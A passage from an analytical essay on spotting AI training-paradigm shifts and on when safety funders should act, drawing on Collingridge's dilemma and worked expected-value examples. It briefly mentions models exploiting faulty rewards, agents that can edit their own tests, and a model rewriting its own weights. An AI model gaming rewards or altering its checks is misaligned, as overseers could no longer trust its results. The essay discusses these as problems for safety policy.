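A break may also reflect what the tests cover. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits eight kinds of curve to past scores and compares how well each predicts later ones. Progress had sped up on ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests, but not on WeirdML V2, where a model has five attempts to write working code and no outside tools. That could be because developers had not trained for such conditions, or because the test has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The three measures on which progress sped up rely heavily on mathematics and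 programming, where computers can check answers and reinforcement learning works best.

Even a real break in the trend takes time to show. ECI estimates for recent leading models are uncertain by about 3 points in either direction. If progress sped up from 6 to 14 points a year without a jump, the difference would take four or five months to exceed that margin. Some transitions may also cause no break. ECI has risen at a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, while developers adopted agent training.

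A newer measure, the perplexity of base models over time, could help show where gains come from. In December 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #197* reported that OpenAI had published this for its own models. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so it mainly reflects pretraining. If test scores began rising faster while perplexity kept falling at its old rate, the extra progress would probably come from a later stage of training.

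### Computing power and purchases

How developers divide their computing power between methods should be the most direct sign of a transition, because in a transition they move their main effort to another method. But few developers publish this division, and outside estimates are very rough. In its notes on xAI's Grok 4, Epoch AI assumes that reinforcement learning took between 10 and 100 per cent as much computing as pretraining. For Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, it assumes a range of 1 to 100 per cent for additional training.

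Estimates can be wrong even for a fairly open company. Epoch AI estimates that the stages after pretraining used about 4 per cent of the computing for DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, and 18 per cent for R1, released the following month. But DeepSeek later put the cost of R1's extra training at $294,000, which would pay for 147,000 chip hours. If the chips ran as efficiently as they had for V3, R1's share would be only about 8 per cent.

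This sign also tends to come late. Amodei wrote in January 2025 that companies were still spending very little on reinforcement learning for reasoning, although o1 had been out for months. Computing used to serve customers is also hard to interpret, because it may rise either when models reason for longer or when more people use them.

Evaluators with inside access could do better, if companies let them. According to Globaia's summary of a METR assessment from November 2026, Anthropic had planned to check how it divides computing between capabilities and safety, but dropped the check before METR reached a conclusion. A similar check of the split between pretraining and reinforcement learning would be very useful to anyone watching for a transition.

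Purchases can be an earlier sign, because developers need data and RL environments before they can train on them. Scale AI's changing mix of work was a good sign of agent training, but it only became public in about February 2026, probably too late to influence most large developers. Purchases can also mislead observers about which version of a method developers will adopt. OpenAI's labels for individual reasoning steps correctly suggested that it was working on mathematical reasoning, but rewarding individual steps did not become standard.

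Suppliers may not know what their data is for. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report, reports that one supplier to companies building world models knows little about how they will use its data.

### Papers, silence and departures

Anyone can count how often a term appears in new papers, or how quickly a paper collects citations, and compare the rate with earlier years. A sudden rise shows that researchers are interested in a method, but developers may not have adopted it. The rise may also come from a change of vocabulary. Richard Sutton complained in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* that people now say "continual learning" when all learning used to be continual. Since frontier developers publish little about their best methods, a count of papers may also miss the most important work.

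A company may stop publishing on a subject because it has found something valuable, because the idea failed, or because it has become more secretive about everything. OpenAI had already withheld the design and training details of GPT-4 in March 2023, so its later silence about how it trained models to reason was hard to interpret.

Departures are easy to date, but founders have to persuade investors that the existing companies are missing something. A departure is more informative when the person has changed their mind. Yann LeCun and Sutton had criticised large language models for years, so their new companies mostly show that they found the money to act on old beliefs. Jerry Tworek, who left OpenAI, did change his mind. According to 机器之心's *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026), a Chinese report on his new company, he had believed that large-scale reinforcement learning was the last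 missing piece, and worked on it himself. He came to doubt this when higher test scores did not fully carry over to real work. But insiders can be badly wrong. In 2024, Tworek thought artificial general intelligence might arrive in 2025.

Replication is better evidence that a method works, because rivals have no reason to exaggerate each other's results. DeepSeek published R1 about four months after o1-preview, and other teams reached comparable results by May. Fast replication also suggests that a method will spread quickly. But replication can't happen until there is a result to copy, and companies may replicate one another's work in secret. Training a model on a rival's outputs doesn't count as replication, because it shows only that the rival's model works.

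### What could outsiders have seen before o1?

The table gives the dates of the main public signs of the move to reasoning models. The last column shows the time from each sign to May 2025, when most developers had probably settled on rewarding models for their results.

| Date | Public sign | Warning before o1-preview | Time left before the default settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | Researchers compare rewarding steps with rewarding results | 22 months | 30 months |
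| May 2023 | OpenAI publishes its own comparison and its step labels | 16 months | 24 months |
| November 2023 | Reuters reports that an OpenAI project called Q* can solve school mathematics problems | 10 months | 18 months |
| February 2024 | DeepSeek publishes GRPO, the algorithm it later used for R1 | 7 months | 15 months |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet does unusually well at software engineering | 3 months | 11 months |
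| July 2024 | Reuters reports that OpenAI is working on reasoning under the name Strawberry | 2 months | 10 months |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek publishes R1 and its recipe | None (4 months late) | 4 months |
| March 2025 | METR points out that its trend has become steeper since 2024 | None (6 months late) | 2 months |
| After December 2025 | Epoch AI dates the break in its index to April 2024 | None (at least 15 months late) | None (at least 7 months late) |

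The earliest signs were also the weakest. The first attempts to train models by rewarding correct answers had disappointing results, so a careful observer could have read all the papers on the method from 2022 and 2023 and still expected it to fail.

The press reports were more specific, but they relied on unnamed sources and internal documents, so outsiders could not test their claims. Ilya Sutskever's departure from OpenAI looked important, but the company he founded in June 2024, Safe Superintelligence, didn't disclose its method, so outsiders could learn little about reasoning models from its founding.

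A funder that started a programme like the Alignment Project after the Q* report could have awarded grants by June 2024, three months before o1-preview. If it had started after the Strawberry report, it would have awarded them in February 2025, with about three months left. Epoch AI's researchers dated their break only afterwards, so a funder could not have used the five months' warning it appears to give.

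This backtest overstates how reliable the signs are, because we chose them knowing which method succeeded. A fair test must also include methods that showed the same signs but did not take over.

### Architectures that did not replace the transformer

Several designs have been proposed as alternatives to the transformer. In July 2023, researchers at Microsoft and Tsinghua University presented the Retentive Network in a paper subtitled "A Successor to Transformer for Large Language Models". Mamba, which followed in December, replaces attention with a running summary of the text, so the computation needed to read a document grows much more slowly with its length. In the paper's tests, a Mamba model with just under three billion parameters matched transformers twice its size. Mamba attracted a great deal of research, and developers including Nvidia now combine it with attention in some models,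 but it hasn't replaced the transformer as the usual design.

Google's Titans architecture, from December 2024, adds a small memory module that updates its own weights when it receives unexpected input, while the main model stays fixed. In November 2025 Google followed it with Nested Learning, which drew crowds at a major conference. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that people in AI hailed both as steps towards continual learning. Neither had become standard by late 2026, although either still could.

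These proposals shared some of the features that made reasoning research look promising, including good results on small models and enthusiastic experts. Small models take little compute to test, but their results don't show whether an advantage will survive at a hundred times the size or on chips and software that suit transformers, so many of these results are false alarms.

### How often would a good sign be right?

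Suppose there are 20 candidates for the next paradigm, and one of them will become standard. A sign catches 80 per cent of real shifts and also appears for 10 per cent of the other candidates. On average it will flag 0.8 real shifts and 1.9 false ones, because 10 per cent of 19 is 1.9. The chance that a flagged candidate is the real one is therefore

0.8 / (0.8 + 1.9) ≈ 30 per cent

The sign is probably better than most of those above, but it is still wrong about 70 per cent of the time. The next table shows what would improve it.

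| Sign | Real shifts flagged | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.80 | 1.90 | 30% |
| Catches every real shift | 1.00 | 1.90 | 34% |
| Half as many false alarms | 0.80 | 0.95 | 46% |
| Two independent signs, both present | 0.64 | 0.19 | 77% |
| Appears for half of the other candidates | 0.80 | 9.50 | 8% |

Halving the false alarms helps much more than catching every real shift. Requiring two signs before raising an alarm helps most, although it would miss 36 per cent of real shifts. The signs also have to be independent. The Q* and Strawberry reports both concerned OpenAI's work on reasoning, so together they were weaker evidence than reports about two different companies would have been.

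This sign would be useful even if it were usually wrong, because it would narrow the list from 20 candidates to about three, which a small team could study closely.

### Continual learning

Frontier models stop learning when training ends. A chatbot that remembers a customer usually does so by looking up stored notes, without updating its weights. In continual learning, the model would keep updating its weights from experience after deployment. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what the model learned before. Transformer notes that researchers first observed this in small networks more than 35 years ago.

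Amodei said in August 2025 that the problem might be easier than it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. But in August 2026, Tworek still regarded it as unsolved. He and Rohan Anil, who had helped lead pretraining for Google's Gemini, founded Core Automation to work on it. They want to build the ability to learn into the architecture, which would not necessarily require abandoning the transformer. Since Tworek came from reinforcement learning and Anil from pretraining, the company is a stronger sign of a transition than most start-ups.

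Recent results are modest. In November 2026, researchers at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and five other American universities had a model with 27 billion parameters edit its own weights. The model could run itself up to 20 times to test an edit, but had no training tools. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that the best edit raised its accuracy on new mathematics problems from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent. Three smaller models either made no edit or damaged themselves. Continual learning requires gains to accumulate, but every session started from the original weights. The newspaper found no independent replication ten days after the preprint appeared.

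The researchers proposed that a person should approve every model that has changed itself. This could be an important default if continual learning becomes standard, because safety tests before release would no longer cover everything the model later learns.

### World models

A world model predicts how a situation will change, including what will happen if someone acts. LeCun's version, JEPA, predicts an abstract summary of what comes next and ignores details such as individual pixels. An agent could use it to compare possible actions before choosing one. LeCun left Meta to pursue this at AMI, and in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) he calls large language models a dead end. *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (AP, 2026) reports that Louis Castricato came to a similar conclusion about his own work after nearly eight years studying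 language models.

Investors and researchers are both active in this field. Inc. Russia reports that the start-up Odyssey raised $310 million in June 2026, and that the chip maker AMD plans to buy World Labs, another such company, for $8.2 billion. On 11 November, a university institute in Abu Dhabi released PAN 2, which turns a scene and a described action into a video of what might happen. WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026) reports that the release includes the weights and training code, so outsiders can check and adapt the model.

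Test results also need careful reading here. Odyssey's best version scored 66.1 on a test of physical behaviour when a selection method picked one of eight videos for each task. Without selection, it averaged 63.4 over four runs.

It is also unclear whether world models would replace the present paradigm or support it. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* describes Google's Genie 4 as a source of simulated places where robots and software agents can train. Used this way, a world model supplies RL environments more cheaply, so its success would strengthen agent training. World Labs' latest model is a transformer, and the company claims in *Atlas* (2026) that the model improves with more training compute. A burst of papers about "world models" would therefore not show whether researchers were extending the present paradigm or pursuing LeCun's more radical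 plan.

### Oak Lab

Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab in July 2026, after leaving John Carmack's company Keen Technologies (Constantin (2026), *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). They want an agent to learn from the results of its actions rather than by imitating a large collection of human writing. According to The Indian Express, their long-term goal is a trillion-parameter agent that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses.

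Oak Lab's agents are supposed to learn without storing or replaying data. This is demanding because mixing old data with new is a common way to prevent forgetting. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop, an algorithm that repeatedly resets a few little-used units so that a network can keep learning. He also considers synthetic data a big mistake, arguing that the world is far more complex than any simulator. If he is right, the thousands of environments developers have bought to train agents would lose much of their value.

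Oak Lab has not published anything like R1 that competitors would rush to copy. *年近70，强化学习之父Sutton创业成立Oak Lab，向LLM范式宣战* (钟, 2026) reports that David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, has also started a company that relies on reinforcement learning. But Silver was a student of Sutton, Oak Lab's founder, so the two companies are not independent evidence that the approach will work.

### Which signs are present?

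| Sign | Continual learning | World models | Oak Lab's approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break in capability trends | No | No | No |
| More computing power | Unknown | Some, at specialist companies and Google | No public evidence |
| Purchases of data | Unknown | Yes | Not expected, given its method |
| Growing research interest | Yes, but without a careful count | Yes, though the term covers several methods | Unclear |
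| Companies falling silent | Unclear | Secretive about products | No, its founders discuss their plans |
| Researchers founding companies | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Replicated result that beats current frontier models at general work | No | No | No |

All three candidates have departures, so departures don't help to choose between them. They may be closer to the sign in the last row of the base-rate table, for which only 8 per cent of alarms are right. None of the three candidates has a break in the trend or a replicated result, which are the hardest signs to produce with money or enthusiasm.

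Continual learning looks most likely to become a paradigm of its own. People at a frontier company expect to solve it, and developers could add it to the models they already sell. World models have more products, but those products fit easily into agent training. Oak Lab's work would bring the largest change if it succeeded, but it has the least public evidence so far.

Globaia reports METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had about doubled by October 2026, a possible break that needs watching. The estimate covers one developer and includes unreleased models, and METR said the public had to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal. Faster progress could also come from AI systems helping with research under the existing paradigm, so we could not infer from it which training method was responsible.

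### Could present methods be enough?

Perhaps none of these candidates will replace the current paradigm. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* finds little hard evidence that scaling is about to stop working, and ECI has shown no slowdown in two years. Developers also have substitutes for continual learning, such as letting a model search a database, giving it very long documents to read, or adding a small set of trainable weights to a fixed model. Nathan Lambert has called continual learning "the ultimate algorithmic nerd snipe" and expects larger systems to eventually do something indistinguishable from it.

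Frequent retraining may be another substitute. OpenAI released five numbered versions from GPT-5.2 in December 2025 to GPT-5.6 in July 2026, about one every seven and a half weeks. If each new version can learn from recent failures, customers may not care much that its weights are fixed between releases. However, the developer chooses what to teach each version for all customers, so it won't necessarily learn how one hospital organises its records. Tworek complains that real work is full of such cases.

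Steady progress doesn't rule out a transition either. Non-reasoning models were still improving when o1-preview came out and kept improving for months afterwards. Developers moved to reinforcement learning because it offered more capability for the same money, so they may well abandon the current method while it is still working.

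## When should one act, if knowledge is poorest while change is cheapest?

A funder that spots a paradigm transition early still has to decide what to push for. Developers can change their defaults easily at that stage, but few people have used the new method enough to know which default is safer. A year later the answer may be clear, but most developers will have settled on a default.

### Collingridge's dilemma

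David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that people can avoid a technology's harmful effects only if they know about them and can still change the technology. At first they lack the knowledge, and by the time they have it, change has become slow and expensive. Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012) quotes his shortest statement of the problem, which begins "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen".

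Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, repeats Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 manufacturers could easily have changed its design, but nobody could predict the air pollution or the effects of lead in petrol. By the time these were obvious, the car had become entrenched, Collingridge's term for a technology that is hard to change because many others that depend on it would have to change too.

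David made a similar argument about technical standards in 1987. Government agencies have the most influence over a standard when they know least about which one to choose, so he compared them to blind giants.

David's later work on path dependence suggests that early decision-makers tend to miss what other people will build around their choices. According to him, neither of the rival groups behind the Betamax and VHS video formats expected films on tape and rental shops to matter much. Similarly, an AI company can test whether a scoring rule improves its agents' code, but it can't easily tell whether other developers will copy the rule or how it will affect much more capable models.

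### Waiting, learning and correcting mistakes

David advised governments to delay irreversible commitments, keep options open for longer than impatient companies would like, and pay for better information, rather than try to choose the best technology before the market makes a mistake. Information is worth more when a choice is harder to undo. But people go without the benefits of a decision while governments wait, so waiting stops being worthwhile when new evidence arrives too slowly to justify the delay.

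Berg similarly finds that the case for compulsory technical standards is weakest when a technology has diverse uses and is changing rapidly. Both are true of AI agents.

Collingridge's answer was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. A mistake should come to light quickly, do little damage in the meantime and cost little to fix. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, list the features he thought made a technology hard to correct: long lead times, large units, heavy capital investment and dependence on specialised infrastructure. A frontier data centre has all four, while a scoring rule has none, at least until a company has built thousands of environments around it.

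Croy objects that flexibility costs money too, and that early on nobody knows how much to spend on it. In 1908 a car maker couldn't have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution, because nobody had the foresight or the instruments. The mistakes that flexibility guards against may also turn out to be trivial. Croy recommends pursuing a variety of approaches while knowledge is scarce, including some that are easy to correct, and concentrating on the better ones as evidence accumulates.

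He also points out that people are rarely completely ignorant. People in 1990 could predict the effects of electric cars far better than people in 1908 could predict those of petrol cars. Agent training resembled the electric car in at least one respect, because researchers already knew from earlier reinforcement learning that a model may exploit a faulty reward. They therefore had good reason to protect the tests before anyone had trained agents on a large scale. They had much less reason to be confident about how groups of agents should report one another's misconduct.

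### Critical junctures

Political scientists call similar periods in the history of institutions critical junctures. Giovanni Capoccia and R. Daniel Kelemen defined these in 2007 as periods in which people's choices are much more likely than usual to affect the outcome, and which are short compared with how long the consequences last.

They warned that a critical juncture need not end in change, because people may have a real choice and still keep what they had. OpenAI's 11-day pause in September 2026 may be a small example. The company could have used it to reconsider how it trained its models, but instead it improved its security and then resumed reinforcement learning.

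Historians write more about the periods that produced a new standard than about those in which the old one survived. A funder who learns only from the first kind will be too optimistic about whether a push will work. It is also hard to prove that a juncture caused a much later outcome, because one can usually find earlier events that led up to the juncture itself.

### A timing example

The figures in this example are invented, but they show how the considerations fit together. A funder can push once for one of two defaults. If the push makes the better default standard, the gain is 100 units. If it makes the worse one standard, the loss is 100. If the push fails, nothing changes. Let q be the chance that the funder picks the better default and s the chance that the push takes hold. The expected net value is

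(2q − 1) × s × 100 − cost

The term 2q − 1 is the chance of picking the better default minus the chance of picking the worse one. A funder that is guessing has a q of 0.5, so its push is worth nothing on average, no matter how likely it is to succeed.

| Months since the transition began | q | s | Cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.6 | 1 | 5 |
| 6 | 0.65 | 0.5 | 3 | 12 |
| 12 | 0.80 | 0.3 | 10 | 8 |
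| 24 | 0.90 | 0.1 | 50 | −42 |

Month 6 is the best of these dates, even though the push costs three times as much then as at the start. Waiting until then barely lowers the chance of establishing the better default, from 33 to 32.5 per cent, but cuts the chance of establishing the worse one from 27 to 17.5 per cent. By month 24 the funder is nearly sure which default is better, but has only a 9 per cent chance of establishing it, at 50 times the original cost.

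The example also shows what David's advice could be worth. Suppose research before the transition raises q at month 0 from 0.55 to 0.65. Acting at once is then worth 17, compared with 12 for waiting until month 6, the best date in the table. Alternatively, suppose developers agree to leave the choice open, so that at month 12 a push still costs 3 and has a 50 per cent chance of success. Acting then is worth 27, so the funder could spend up to 15 units on keeping the choice open and do at least as well as by pushing at month 6.

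### What moves the best date?

The next table changes one assumption at a time. "Learning" means the rise in q.

| What changes | Best date | Net value |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Month 6 | 12 |
| The paradigm lasts two years instead of ten | Month 0 | 0.2 |
| The transition is twice as fast, but learning isn't | Month 3 | 7 |
| The transition is four times as fast, but learning isn't | Month 0 | 5 |
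| The worse default does twice as much harm | Month 12 | 2 |
| The worse default does a fifth as much harm | Month 0 | 27 |

If the 100 units represent ten years of use, a default that disappears with a two-year paradigm is worth only 20. An immediate push is then barely worth the effort, and a push at month 6 is worth nothing. Waiting six months is better than acting at once only if the paradigm lasts more than about 27 months. If it lasts less than 20 months, no push in the example is worthwhile. This calculation slightly overstates the value of waiting, because it ignores that a later push leaves less time to benefit before the paradigm ends.

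AI systems that help with research could shorten the transition as well. If everything happens twice as fast, including learning, month 3 is like month 6 in the original example, and acting then is still worth 12. But some kinds of learning may not speed up as much, because they depend on people seeing how models behave in real use. If q rises in a straight line at its old rate, it is only 0.60 in month 3, and acting then is worth 7. With a transition four times as fast, the funder can't learn enough to justify waiting even six weeks.

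Faster AI research therefore brings forward the best date to act, whether or not understanding keeps up. If understanding keeps up, the funder acts at the same stage of a shorter transition and can expect to achieve as much as before. If it falls behind, the funder can expect to achieve less, and may do best to act at the start because it would learn too little by waiting. Either way, the funder needs to have its money ready. A fund that takes seven months to award grants, as the Alignment Project did, would miss all the best dates in the table except month 12 unless it had started work before the transition.

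The last two rows support Collingridge's preference for decisions that are easy to correct. When a mistake does little harm, the funder can act at once, although waiting until month 6 is almost as good, at 26. When a mistake does twice as much harm as the right choice does good, the funder does best to wait a year, even though its push will then probably fail.

Not every choice starts with a q of 0.55. If the funder is already 90 per cent sure that sealed tests are better than tests an agent can edit, pushing for them at month 0 is worth 47. A single date for acting on the whole transition therefore makes little sense. The funder should act early where knowledge carries over from earlier methods and later where the question is new.

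### How long does a steering gain last?

Ten years is an optimistic assumption for AI. Agent training was close to standard about 17 months after o1-preview's release. In the example, a default that suited only the first reasoning models would not have lasted long enough to justify even an early push.

However, defaults often survive a change of paradigm. Developers have used RLHF since 2022 and have rewarded final answers since about spring 2025, and we can't yet tell how much longer they will do either. But the decline in monitorability showed that a default such as readable reasoning can stay in place while losing much of its value for safety.

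A gain also lasts only until the same change would have happened without the intervention. If a safer default remains standard for ten years, but developers would have adopted it on their own one year later than they did, the funder has gained one year of use, worth 10 units in the example. By Christiano's account, his work on RLHF sped up something OpenAI would probably have developed anyway, so most of the years in which developers have used it don't count as gains from his work.

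These cases suggest planning for a gain of perhaps one to four years, though it could be longer. This is a rough judgment based on a few defaults, two of which developers still use. A gain that short favours inexpensive efforts and reusable tools, and makes an expensive campaign over one detail of training hard to justify.

### Acting early on a best guess

The simplest policy is to choose a default at the start and support it. In the example, this requires only 1 unit but has a 27 per cent chance of making the worse option standard.

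Expert advice may not help much when the few experts lack evidence or all rely on the same source. Genus and Stirling recall that in the 1930s the leading authority on lead in the environment was so influential that his findings led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure. In the autumn of 2024, outside specialists disagreed about something as basic as whether o1 searched through possible steps. A funder that asked only one of them would have overestimated how much it knew.

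Rules are riskier than grants at this stage. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) compares the harms of preparing for advanced AI too early and too late. The harm from acting too late is easy to see and to blame on someone, but the harm from premature regulation is harder to notice because nobody can count the projects that researchers never began. Premature rules can also favour large companies, which can afford to comply, over start-ups and open developers.

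An early guess therefore works best when it is easy to abandon. For example, a grant could end after a year unless outside reviewers recommend renewing it. The reviewers should be people who did not choose the original default, since people tend to defend what they have backed.

### Keeping several approaches alive

A funder that can't tell which default is better can support more than one. This costs more because the funder pays for work it expects to discard, and it leaves fewer people improving each approach. Genus and Stirling describe this trade-off in Collingridge's work, where many small projects are more flexible than a few large ones but lose economies of scale. In Arthur's model, the funder also has to keep helping whichever approach is behind, or the leading one will eventually win.

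The policy fails if developers commit to one option while the funder is still comparing them. Competition makes this likely. In Collingridge's view, competition can narrow the range of options, because rivals get so used to one idea of the future that they compete to perfect it and stop looking for others. A university team might study latent and readable reasoning equally well in small models without affecting what frontier companies do. Spreading a small budget over many methods can also leave each with results too weak to persuade anybody.

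Croy adds that extra options are useful only if people might prefer them later, so a funder needs some ability to predict. He also accepts that a less flexible approach can be reasonable when time is short, as in the search for a cure for AIDS.

A funder can reduce the cost by making switching easier instead of supporting every approach in full. Historians of technology call a device that connects incompatible systems a gateway. Thomas Edison did not expect anyone to invent an economical converter between his direct-current supply and alternating-current networks, but such a converter let the two work together. The AI equivalent might be a library of RL environments that records each intermediate step as well as the final result. A developer that rewards results today could later reward steps without rebuilding its environments. Berg notes that gateways can also weaken the incentive to agree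 on a standard, which is a drawback if the funder already knows which standard it wants.

### Preparing measures to use when a sign appears

The funder can also do much of the preparation early and wait for evidence before releasing the money. It might draft a grant programme, find reviewers, write test software and decide what evidence would be enough. Similarly, a regulator could prepare reporting questions for a method that hardly anyone uses yet.

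Sarma and colleagues recommend this kind of preparation, with explicit signs that would make decision-makers reconsider their plans. Their examples include AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own, or automating more than half of AI research. But they warn against "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI systems have passed professional exams and outgrown tests meant to last for years, and policy didn't change dramatically after any one of them. Thresholds are hard to define in advance, people dispute their importance when a model reaches them, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody foresaw. Language models drafted most of the report and researchers revised it. Its warning is plausible, but it gives no detailed case of a trigger that worked.

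A sensible compromise is to commit in advance to making a decision by a set date once the sign appears. For example, a foundation preparing for continual learning could commit its board to meet within two weeks if two unrelated companies report that a model has kept improving through several months of weight updates. The board would then decide whether to release $5 million for tools that test updated models. It could say no if the results looked weak, but it couldn't put off the decision until the next annual meeting.

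The cost of preparing depends on the number of false alarms. Suppose preparation lets the funder act at month 0 with a q of 0.65, which is worth 17 units instead of the 12 from waiting until month 6. The sign in the earlier base-rate example catches 80 per cent of real shifts and flags 2.7 candidates on average. The average gain is therefore 0.8 × 5, or 4 units, spread over 2.7 sets of preparations. Each set has to cost less than about 1.5 units, which is half the price of the push at month 6.

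Preparations that suit any candidate paradigm are easier to justify. Sarma and colleagues list several that would stay useful after a paradigm change, such as technical expertise, the capacity to evaluate AI systems, ways of tracking capabilities and forums for international coordination. They concede that if the shortest forecasts are right, many of these preparations will not be ready in time.

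This policy can fail even when the sign is good. The sign may come too late, as the break in Epoch AI's index did for reasoning models. A funder that checks for signs once a year will notice them six months late on average, which is too late if the best date is month 3. Companies may conceal the evidence once they know it will lead to new rules. Officials may see the sign and do nothing, because preparing a measure doesn't create the political support to use it.

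A funder can use different policies for different choices. With continual learning, it could already push developers to save a copy of a model before each update, since this is useful under almost any version of the method and easy to stop. How to test a model that changes every day is much less settled, so the funder could support several approaches on a small scale. It could hold most of its money until someone has shown that such models work, then spend it on the tools developers turn out to need.
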